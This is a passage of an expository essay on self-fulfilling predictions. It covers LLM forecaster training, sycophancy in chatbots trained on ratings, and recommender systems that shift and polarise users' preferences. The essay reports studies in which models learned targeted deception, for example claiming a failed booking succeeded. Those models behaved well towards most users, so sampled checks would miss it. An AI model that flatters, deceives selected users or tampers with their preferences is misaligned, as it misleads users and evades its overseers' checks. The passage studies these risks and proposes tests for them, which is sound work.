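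Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. To check whether higher accuracy alone explained these differences, the researchers also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training had caused larger shifts than the others, but at low accuracy they had caused smaller ones.

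Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, so the results don't measure how much a real news service changes its readers. But they show that changing how developers select models can increase the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. A developer might make such a change only to speed up training.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how a predictor could come to exploit its influence if nobody deliberately trains it through the effects of its predictions. He identifies four ways:

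- The model searches. By design or because it has learned to, it considers several predictions and outputs the one with the best expected score. Such a model could work out that 0% is the best report for our bank, even if gradient descent produced it.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
- The model learns only from historical data but generalises to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
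- Developers create powerful models by some process that does not use gradients.

Hudson also gives an example in which gradient descent and the best score lead to different forecasts, though neither result is good. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and 20% with it. As in the epidemic example, no forecast is self-consistent, and gradient descent keeps moving the forecast back and forth across 70%.

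The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the closest forecast to 90% that doesn't trigger the extra care. It also results in the highest mortality, 90%. Under gradient descent with very small training steps, the forecast would spend about five sevenths of the time at or below the threshold, and about 70% of the patients would die. Giving them all extra care would have kept mortality at 20%. A predictor that doesn't steer can still do great harm if people have built a bad rule around its forecasts.

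### How developers train language-model forecasters

Developers mostly train these forecasters on questions that have already been resolved. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on news events. The model forecast each event as of several dates between August 2025 and February 2026, and for each forecast it could search only articles published by that date. Its reward was based on the Brier loss, which measures the error in its probabilities. On later test questions with two or more possible answers, its average loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

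*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also hid later information from the model and scored its forecasts against what had happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an earlier approach that trained a model to imitate reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the market's. That approach selects by outcome, but this does not matter on resolved questions, because the model's forecasts cannot have affected events that were already over. In effect, f is flat, so the honest report scores best.

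Such a model can still learn how people respond to forecasts. Voters and investors may have reacted to Polymarket's odds, for example, and news articles describe many reactions to official forecasts. But training doesn't reward the model for using anything it learns from these reactions to influence events.

The supply of suitable questions is limited. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, explain that developers have difficulty using events a model already knows about, which rules out much of the past. New questions arrive every day, so developers have a reason to train on live events.

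*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the outcomes of events it has forecast. Each evening, the system collects questions whose answers should be known the next day, and the model searches the web and gives a probability for each. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes and uses them to update the model. Training improved the accuracy of three open models over successive rounds. One example question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range, which no forecast can affect.

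Training a predictor on live outcomes risks teaching it to steer if developers first publish its forecasts or sell them to people who act on them. If nobody sees a forecast before the event, it cannot change the outcome, so training on it is as safe in this respect as training on an old question.

Even then, a lot depends on which forecasts the training compares. Ye and colleagues use a method that draws a group of forecasts for each question, scores them all against the same outcome, and strengthens those that beat the group's average. Their analysis assumes that the forecasts do not affect the outcome. Suppose instead that they do, that the model draws forecasts of 20% and 40% for our bank, and that the developers publish one at random and score both.

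| | Expected loss of the 20% forecast | Expected loss of the 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| After publishing 20% (28% of banks fail) | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| After publishing 40% (36% of banks fail) | 0.256 | 0.232 |

If the developers scored only the published forecasts, the average loss would be 0.208 for 20% and 0.232 for 40%, so they would favour 20%. If they score both forecasts every time, the average losses are 0.232 for 20% and 0.224 for 40%, so they favour 40%, which is closer to the honest forecast of one third. Publishing 20% makes the bank's fate easier to predict, but this improves the scores of both forecasts, so most of the advantage cancels out. The developers lose this protection if they later choose between whole models by their average loss on separate sets of events.

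Training can also make a forecaster exaggerate for reasons unrelated to its influence. The standard version of the group method divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues show that this can change the probabilities that training pushes forecasts towards, and they leave the division out. For example, if an event has a fixed 30% chance and a large group of forecasts varies slightly around 30%, the scores spread out more when the event happens than when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives less weight to the cases where it happens, and by their formula, training pushes the forecasts towards about 16%. An auditor who found a forecaster understating risks would need to rule out this kind of flaw before concluding that it had learned to steer.

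A company could train every version of its forecaster on old questions and still select for steering if it keeps whichever version earns the most. Each version has affected its own customers, and those effects can change how much it earns. Selecting for profit may also reward errors that selecting for accuracy would penalise, for example if alarming forecasts attract more subscribers.

It is harder to know how a model trained only on resolved questions will behave once it starts to have influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things that a language model might turn out to be after training, including a model of the world that predicts what it would observe and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy. These two could give identical answers on resolved questions, so we couldn't tell them apart by their training scores. But once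 people acted on its forecasts, the agent would have a reason to announce 0% for our bank.

Hubinger and colleagues think training is more likely to produce a system that pursues the intended objective if that objective is prediction, because prediction is relatively simple. They define a predictor as a system that makes each output as accurate as possible and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. This would rule out manipulation across questions, but it does not settle what the predictor should say when several answers to one question would each come true if predicted.

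### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, which the answers directly affect. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. It could also learn to say what pleases people, whether or not it is true.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models learned to win approval by harmful means, such as encouraging a user's bad habits or claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved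 well towards almost everyone else, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The experiments show that rewarding a model for pleasing users can teach it targeted deception. They do not show how often this happens with real people, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond.

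A milder case involved a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update partly because users in a trial seemed to like it.

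OpenAI said it would treat flattery as a reason to block future releases. When it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, it measured flattery directly and penalised it. In OpenAI's own offline tests, the main GPT-5 model scored about a third as high for flattery as GPT-4o. But many users missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers after they complained. Even if a developer removes approval from the training reward, it can still face commercial pressure to offer the model that people like best.

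I would count the GPT-4o update as steering in the broad sense, even if the model didn't plan to manipulate anyone, because training favoured answers for winning users' approval at the expense of truth. The update doesn't show that training on ratings always has this result, since OpenAI had changed several things at once.

### A predictor that does not model itself

If a system had to represent its own influence in order to steer, developers might prevent steering by keeping the system ignorant of itself. Demski's story about an imaginary prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, started a debate about this in 2019. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. It might know that a machine like itself existed, but would treat that machine like any other object in the world. While working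 out a prediction, it would not yet know what the prediction was, so it could not take the prediction's effects into account.

Demski replied in the comments with the example of a person who often asks the machine what he will do and tends to do what it predicts. At first the machine predicts him as it would anyone. Its predictions make his behaviour slightly more regular, it learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make his behaviour more regular still. Predictions that work well as suggestions are especially likely to last. The predictions eventually become self-consistent, although the machine doesn't search for self-consistent predictions and has no model of itself.

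The same thing happens when developers retrain the forecaster for the three-depositor bank. Its forecasts become self-fulfilling, but I would not call this steering, because the first forecast determines where the forecasts settle, regardless of their effects or their score. A system that is ignorant of itself can therefore still shape events, though its ignorance may stop it from deliberately choosing which events to bring about.

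A system might have learned that another machine's forecasts usually come true and that important people act on them. If it searches for a consistent account of the future, it will tend to settle on one in which the other machine's forecast is self-fulfilling. If it publishes this account and people believe it, they may make it come true.

A common reply is that developers can keep a predictor from learning to steer through careful credit assignment, which means deciding which outputs get the reward for a result. They could train only on forecasts that nobody saw before the event, so nobody could act on them. Lukas Finnveden argued that gradient descent would eventually favour a model that finds self-consistent forecasts if its predictions affected its training data. But he agreed with John_Maxwell that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably would not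 behave this way.

This reply deals with the person in Demski's example, because the machine would never learn from the behaviour it had changed. But it does not guarantee good behaviour after deployment, because a very capable model could work out from general knowledge that its forecasts affect events, even if this had never happened in training. What it did next would depend on how it generalised. Careful credit assignment removes the reward for steering, which seems to me the most important step. Consequence-invariant training is meant to apply the same principle to every signal a system learns from.

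### Evidence from deployed forecasters

There seems to be no published evidence that a deployed forecaster has learned to steer events to improve its score. The clearest results come from environments where researchers created the opportunity to steer. GPT-4o was a chatbot that learned from ratings rather than from the outcomes of forecasts. The usual practice of training on questions that have already been resolved makes steering less likely, though developers seem to have adopted it mainly for convenience.

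The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked and a forecaster's public record would not reveal much. A developer could test for steering by asking a system the same questions twice, once telling it that nobody will see the forecast until the event is over. An honest forecaster's answers may also differ, since publishing a forecast can change the true probability. To tell steering from honest adjustment, the developer would have to know how people react to forecasts, and so what the true probability was with and without publication. They would then check whether the published forecasts had larger errors than the secret ones, in the direction that makes events easier to predict.

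## Recommendation systems and the users they change

Recommendation systems have more opportunity to steer people than forecasters do. A social media feed predicts how a user will respond to each post, its ranking determines which posts she sees, and it usually receives her response within seconds.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, For You, along with documentation of how it works (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system looks up her recent activity and the accounts she follows. It then collects candidate posts from those accounts, and a search model finds others across the network that match her past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.

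A neural network then estimates how likely she is to respond to each remaining post in 15 different ways. These include liking it, replying, watching its video, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report).

Responses such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system makes some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, and then shows the posts with the highest scores.

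The network is a response model, but the weights determine what the system does with the network's predictions. X's documentation doesn't give the weights, so suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.30 |
| An insulting political post | 5% | 6% | 0.2% | 0.55 |

The insulting post ranks first. If a reply counted only 2, the same predictions would give the photo a score of 0.22 and the insulting post 0.07. Replies carried a lot of weight in an earlier version of the code that Twitter released in 2023. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that the post's author then answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet.

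People often reply to a post because it annoys them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study comparing the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The feed's predictions of these users' responses may have been accurate, but a prediction that someone will reply doesn't show whether she will be glad to have seen the post.

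Her response enters her activity history, which can change the next ranking, and becomes training data for later versions of the network. Those data partly reflect the system's own choices, because they cover only the posts it showed her and because a prominent position attracts attention, as in the song-ranking experiment.

### Rewarding what happens later

A ranker of this kind scores each post mainly by the immediate response to it. It can still change what users want, but its score doesn't count the clicks that a change in their tastes would bring next week. Companies have good reasons to look further ahead, because a misleading headline may win a click today and drive the user away tomorrow. Some therefore use reinforcement learning to maximise a sum of present and future rewards,

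r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, such as a click, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the cooking posts she sees and 30% of the political ones, and each political post raises her chance of clicking on the next one by two percentage points, up to 70%. A ranker that considers one post at a time always shows her cooking and gets 12 clicks from 30 posts on average. A system that shows her only politics gets fewer clicks at first, but on average it catches up after 11 posts and has almost 17 clicks after 30. If γ is close to 1, showing only politics earns more reward.

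To find this policy, a system needs some model, explicit or implicit, of how showing a post changes the user. For example, Q-learning's estimates of future reward can include the effect of changed tastes without representing tastes separately.

Optimising for long-term rewards can also benefit the user. If political posts wore her out and she stopped visiting, the same calculation would favour showing her fewer of them. But a click adds the same amount to the sum whether the system served her existing interests well or gave her new ones that were easier to serve.

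The system can't observe those interests directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. They differ in their *hidden user state*, which the system has to infer from behaviour while its recommendations may be changing it.

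### Training on simulated users

A system that learned only by trial and error would have to show real people many bad recommendations, so developers often train it on a simulator. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Pinterest that turns an existing ranker into a simulated user. The learning system recommends a video, the ranker predicts the user's response, and the simulator adds both to the simulated user's recent history before the next recommendation. The reward is a weighted sum of the predicted responses. In a test on real users of a video platform, the trained system increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8%.

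The simulated user's general interests stay fixed during a session, and only her recent history changes. A system trained in this simulation can learn how one video affects her response to the next, but not how to change her tastes over several months. Even within a session, the records may not show whether a video changed people's interests or only reflected them. If people who have just watched one political video often watch another, the first may have made them more interested in politics, or they may have been that interested already.

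Pinterest has also pursued long-term use without a simulator. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicts whether an occasional user will start visiting often. Users who saved images and explored related ones were more likely to do so. Light browsing across many topics was associated with a lower chance, after the researchers accounted for how much each user had seen. They therefore gave a recommendation credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later actions. They also penalised images that users opened and quickly abandoned.

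Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, search results, related images and notifications, and Wang and colleagues report improvements in engagement and retention. The rewards may well favour images people find useful. But they also credit an image with any later saves that result from a change in the user's tastes, and engagement figures can't show how much of the improvement came from such changes.

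The gains from long-term optimisation can be small. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou tested on 20% of its short-video users in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company considered a highly significant gain at its scale.

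Simulators are useful only to the extent that they behave like real people. KuaiSim, a widely available simulator based on Kuaishou data, models clicks, likes, comments and when users leave. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that the simulated clicks varied little from one user to another. Newer simulators use language models. One in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) has a user profile, a memory of past actions and a fatigue system, and its developers hope it can replace some tests on real users.

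*UserArena* (2026) checked several shopping simulators against a real experiment comparing two ranking policies. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates, and the next best only 30%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the difference. The test covered a single comparison and measured only clicks, which are much easier to check than changes in what people want.

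### Estimating preference shifts before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that developers estimate how a recommender will change its users before releasing it. Their method uses ordinary logs, which record the items each user saw and the one she chose. It represents her preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x. The item's value to her is uᵀx, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The method assumes that, among equally common items, the probability of choosing x is proportional to

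exp(βuᵀx),

where β measures how consistently she chooses what she values most.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates what her preferences will be at the next step. The logs don't contain preferences, so the network is trained to make estimates that, combined with the choice rule, give a high probability to what she chose next. Training on many users who saw different items also teaches the network how items change preferences. To predict the effect of a new recommender, a simulation lets it choose items for a simulated user, draws her response from the model, adds both to her history and repeats.

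To decide which changes to worry about, they ask how valuable the items a user chose would have been to someone with different preferences. They first use the user's initial preferences. They then use the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random items, which is their approximation to having no recommender. They call these changes natural preference shifts. For each comparison, the score is low if the items are valuable only under the preferences the recommender has led her to develop.

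Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody knows a real person's preferences well enough to check the estimates. Some preferences made the simulated users' choices easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The penalised version maximised the sum of all three values in the table, not just the first.

| Recommender | Value under the user's current preferences | Value under her initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
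|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into one small region. Users ended up choosing items they would have valued negatively had the recommender not changed their preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far.

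The penalty kept users much closer to both comparisons. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. A company that celebrates a 0.02% gain in retention is unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

These results come from recommenders that learned directly from the simulated users. The penalised recommender did almost as well when the researchers trained it on a model they had estimated from logs. The estimated model was less reliable for checking whether a recommender was safe. Its estimate of the unpenalised long-term recommender's value under natural preferences was 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so a developer could have used it to choose between the two, but not to confirm that the unpenalised one was harmless.

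Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that reinforcement learning would exploit its influence on users' preferences. The simulation also left out things that affect real users' preferences, such as their beliefs about the world.

### Polarising users to make them predictable

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. In the simulation, left-wing users who see right-wing posts become more likely to click on left-wing ones, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. They based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they simplified it heavily.

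One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. But suppose each right-wing post she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.2, up to the simulation's limit of 75%. The recommender could then show her four right-wing posts, followed by 26 left-wing ones, and get about 20 clicks.

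The Q-learning system found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it used left-wing and centrist posts to identify the type of user. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their preferences. It used the same strategy on partisan users whose profiles had not appeared in training.

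A much simpler policy, which picked the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies can compete, but note that the simple policy may polarise users by chance. About a third of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so this policy probably owed some of its success to polarisation too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a harmless policy would have done.

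This behaviour is called *user tampering*. It is learnable if the system can increase its reward by changing the user's preferences. The system exploits this incentive if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change preferences.

Their causal argument explains why the incentive is hard to remove. A recommendation affects a user's opinions, her opinions affect her later clicks, and those clicks are the reward. Some proposed fixes for systems that tamper with their own reward function require that the hidden quantity the system might alter has no effect on what it observes next. In a feed, users' opinions would then have no effect on their recorded clicks, so the system could not learn what to recommend.

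Another proposed fix is to model the user's preferences first, then reward the system according to how that original user would have responded. Changing her preferences would then bring the system no extra reward. But if she became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep serving her old interests. Developers could update the model from her clicks, but the system can influence those clicks, so it would again have an incentive to change her preferences. A good solution would need to separate changes caused by the feed from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the natural-shift comparison as progress on this, but not yet enough.

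The argument shows that these fixes fail or have drawbacks, not that every long-term recommender will learn to tamper. As a compromise, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that the part of a recommender that represents the user should not plan ahead, while the parts that represent other interests, such as those of content creators, should.

### Experiments on real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 4,965 active X users in the United States. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid participants to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts only from accounts the user followed, newest first. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of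 switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
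| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All these effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but politically relevant. Neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

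The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations. It also led people to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of participants assigned to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed chronological. Someone who turned the algorithm off would have kept seeing posts from these accounts. This could explain why switching it off had so little effect, although people who had chosen a chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

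The asymmetry may help explain the results of an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the platforms' owner, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The switch greatly changed the political content users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the experiment could only measure the effect of removing an algorithm from people who had already used it. They also cite an independent experiment that used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. Moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down changed how users felt about the opposing party.

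Neither the simulations nor the experiment on X shows that a deployed feed has learned to select posts because of the changes they cause in users. The simulations show that a recommender can benefit from changing users when researchers design the users' preferences to allow it. The experiment on X shows that a real feed changed some of its users' opinions. But X's feed could have made people more conservative as a side effect of predicting likes and replies, even if their new opinions brought the company no further engagement.

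To test for learned manipulation, a platform could randomly assign users to two rankers with the same data and candidate posts, one trained on immediate responses and the other on long-term engagement. After several months, it could give both groups the same feed and compare their interests. If the long-term ranker had changed its users' interests more, researchers could check whether it had repeatedly shown them posts that drew little immediate response but made later posts more successful, as in the political simulation. To test whether those later gains explained its choices, they could retrain the ranker with rewards that excluded the effect of changed preferences and see whether the pattern disappeared.

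Companies already run the first half of this experiment when they test new recommenders, but the results from Pinterest and Kuaishou are about engagement and retention. Outside researchers can measure users' opinions, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but can't retrain the feed.

### Users who click strategically

People who know that a feed is modelling them may change their behaviour to influence it. Suppose a user would get 1 point of enjoyment from an article about a celebrity's divorce. She has noticed that each such click brings her five more gossip articles, each replacing something she would have enjoyed 0.3 points more. Clicking would gain her 1 point and lose her 1.5, so she scrolls past. She may also click "like" on a friend's dull post so that the feed keeps showing her that friend's posts.

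The ranker will probably infer that she isn't interested in gossip. Although she wanted to read the article, this inference fits the feed she wants, so strategic clicks can sometimes give a platform better information than sincere ones. But they are hard to interpret because they depend on what users believe about the algorithm. If the platform announces that single clicks will no longer affect the feed much, she can safely read the article. Her recorded interest in gossip will rise even though her tastes haven't changed, and a model trained on the logs could wrongly classify this as a preference shift.

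Strategic users could also mislead the method of Carroll and colleagues, which assumes that choices reflect current preferences. When they deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule for how users choose, their estimates remained fairly accurate, and poor predictions of users' choices were a useful sign that the rule was wrong. But a strategic user can make exactly the same choices as a sincere user with different tastes, so the model might predict her choices well and still be wrong about her preferences.

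Users can also protect themselves to some extent by behaving strategically. The political simulation does not model users questioning why they see so many posts they dislike. A real user might mute the accounts or leave, which would make the system's strategy less effective. This protection works only if users notice what is happening, and a run of irritating posts is easier to notice than a gradual change in one's own interests.

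### Which preference shifts are illegitimate?

People often welcome changes in their tastes. Suppose a video service shows a chess lesson to someone who has never played, and a year later she plays every day and is glad she started. This change would count against the recommender in both of the Carroll study's comparisons, since she didn't begin with an interest in chess and random videos would probably not have given her one. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they recommend investigating further when a shift differs greatly from those they consider safe.

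One could instead judge the process that led to the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering would cover the service if it recommended chess because chess players come back more often, even though she benefited. It would not cover a ranker that drew someone into gambling videos by predicting one click at a time. The process matters because it shows whether a system selects content for its power to change people, but it can't be the only test of whether they have been harmed.

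Asking users for their approval also has problems. If the service had asked the chess player in advance whether she wanted a new hobby, she might have said no. Someone may be grateful afterwards that a feed drew her into an extreme political movement, because the feed also changed the standards she uses to judge the result. A platform could require approval both before and after a change, but this would rule out many welcome surprises.

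Changes in political opinions are even harder to judge, because people disagree about which feed is neutral. In the X experiment, news organisations produced about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Someone who trusts those organisations may think the algorithm distorted people's views, while someone who thinks they are biased may say it corrected them. The experiment can measure how far opinions moved, but not which group ended up with better opinions.

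A rule based on consent would avoid some of these disputes. A language-learning app may try to make its users more interested in French, because they have asked for that. Users of a general-purpose feed have not, so it should not select posts for their power to change what users want, even if the company expects users to like the result. Enforcing this rule would still require the kind of experiment that only the platforms can currently run.

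## Forecasting markets while trading in them

A company can change its users through its feed at almost no cost, but a trader pays for her effect on a market. If she buys a share because she forecasts that it will rise, her purchase raises the price she pays and reduces her profit. Trading on a profitable price forecast therefore tends to make the forecast unprofitable, unless enough other people copy it.

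### How a purchase uses up its own profit

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of this effect in 1985. Some traders in the model know what an asset will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price and trades with everyone, sees only the net order flow, which is all purchases minus all sales. As Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the informed trader hides her orders among those of the noise traders. The market maker can't tell them apart, so she takes net buying as a sign that the asset may be worth more, and raises the price in proportion:

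price change = λ × net order flow.

The number λ measures price impact. It is small in a market with a lot of noise trading, because an order there is weak evidence of what the asset is worth.

Suppose a share trades at $100, a forecaster knows it will be worth $102 tomorrow, and λ is $0.001, so that net purchases of 1,000 shares raise the price by $1. The market maker fills the whole order at the new price. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the forecaster's profit on x shares is x(2 − 0.001x).

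| Shares bought | Price paid | Gain per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $100.50 | $1.50 | $750 |
| 1,000 | $101.00 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 1,500 | $101.50 | $0.50 | $750 |
| 2,000 | $102.00 | $0 | $0 |

She does best by buying 1,000 shares, which moves the price halfway to the true value. If she buys 2,000, she earns nothing, even though she was right about the company. Her forecast that the share will be worth $102 stays correct however much she buys, since trading does not affect the company in this model. But her buying undermines the forecast she hoped to profit from, that the price will rise by $2 from its current level, because it raises that level.

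When several traders know the true value, competition between them moves the price closer to it and reduces their combined profit. If two such traders each buy the most profitable amount given what the other buys, they buy 667 shares each and the price rises to $101.33. With ten traders, it rises to $101.82, and together they earn about $330, a third of what one trader would have earned alone. If a company sells the same forecast to ten hedge funds, the forecast is therefore worth much less to each of them than it would be to a single buyer.

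### Algorithms that plan around their own effect

Large investors use execution algorithms to split big orders into small ones, because a single large sale would push the price down before they had finished selling. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) uses a common model of this problem. With the paper's figures, each unit sold lowers the price of everything sold in the same period by 0.2 cents and all later prices by 0.1 cents. A lone seller with 100 units of a $10 asset would lose $20 by selling them all at once, but only $6.50 by selling ten in each of ten periods.

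The two price effects form a crude response model that summarises the reactions of everyone in the market in two numbers. Systems like this have been in commercial use for years, which makes trading one of the clearest cases of software that plans around people's reactions to it. Most execution algorithms try to keep their effect on the price small, but a manipulator could use the same estimates to move the price deliberately.

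### Forecasts that others copy

A trusted public forecast can cause a price rise rather than remove the chance to profit from one. Suppose the forecaster in the example buys 1,000 shares at $101, then announces that the price will reach $110. Her followers buy 9,000 shares, raising the price to $110. She sells at $109 and makes $8,000, eight times what she could have earned from her honest forecast. Her followers have paid $110 for shares worth $102.

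A forecaster who trades in the market she predicts has an incentive to steer it, because moving the price can increase her trading profit as well as any accuracy score. For example, she can buy a stock, recommend it, and sell once the price rises. US courts have treated this tactic, called scalping, as fraud when an adviser does it secretly. It works only while people trust her, and the price will eventually fall back if nothing about the company has changed.

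The investor George Soros argued in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) that prices often change the companies behind them. He called this two-way influence reflexivity. In one of his examples, investors in the 1960s paid high prices for shares in conglomerates because their earnings per share were growing fast. The conglomerates used these expensive shares to buy companies with cheaper shares, which raised their own earnings per share and seemed to prove investors right. The boom ended when the conglomerates could no longer find acquisitions large enough to keep up the growth.

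Critics mainly object that reflexivity can explain any boom or crash afterwards but can't predict when one will start or end. Such feedback also doesn't rule out correct forecasts, as the 1954 results on public predictions showed. To make Soros's claim testable, someone would have to estimate how much a rise in a company's share price adds to its real value. If a $1 rise in the price adds 10 cents of value per share, a mistaken forecast soon loses support, but if it adds nearly a dollar, the mistake can last a long time.

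### When a trading signal becomes public

Finance researchers regularly publish signals that have predicted share returns, such as low prices relative to company assets. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of them. Returns from trading on the signals were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

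The first fall cannot be a reaction to publication, and it puts an upper limit on how much of the original result could have been a statistical accident. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

Later work supports the finding for the United States but makes the explanation less certain. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found that returns fell reliably after publication only in the United States. They suggest that obstacles to trading keep shares mispriced elsewhere. American markets also became much cheaper to trade in during the early 2000s, which could have weakened many signals, published or not. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, allowed for trading costs, publication and these newer conditions, and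 estimated that the average signal would earn only about 0.04% a month.

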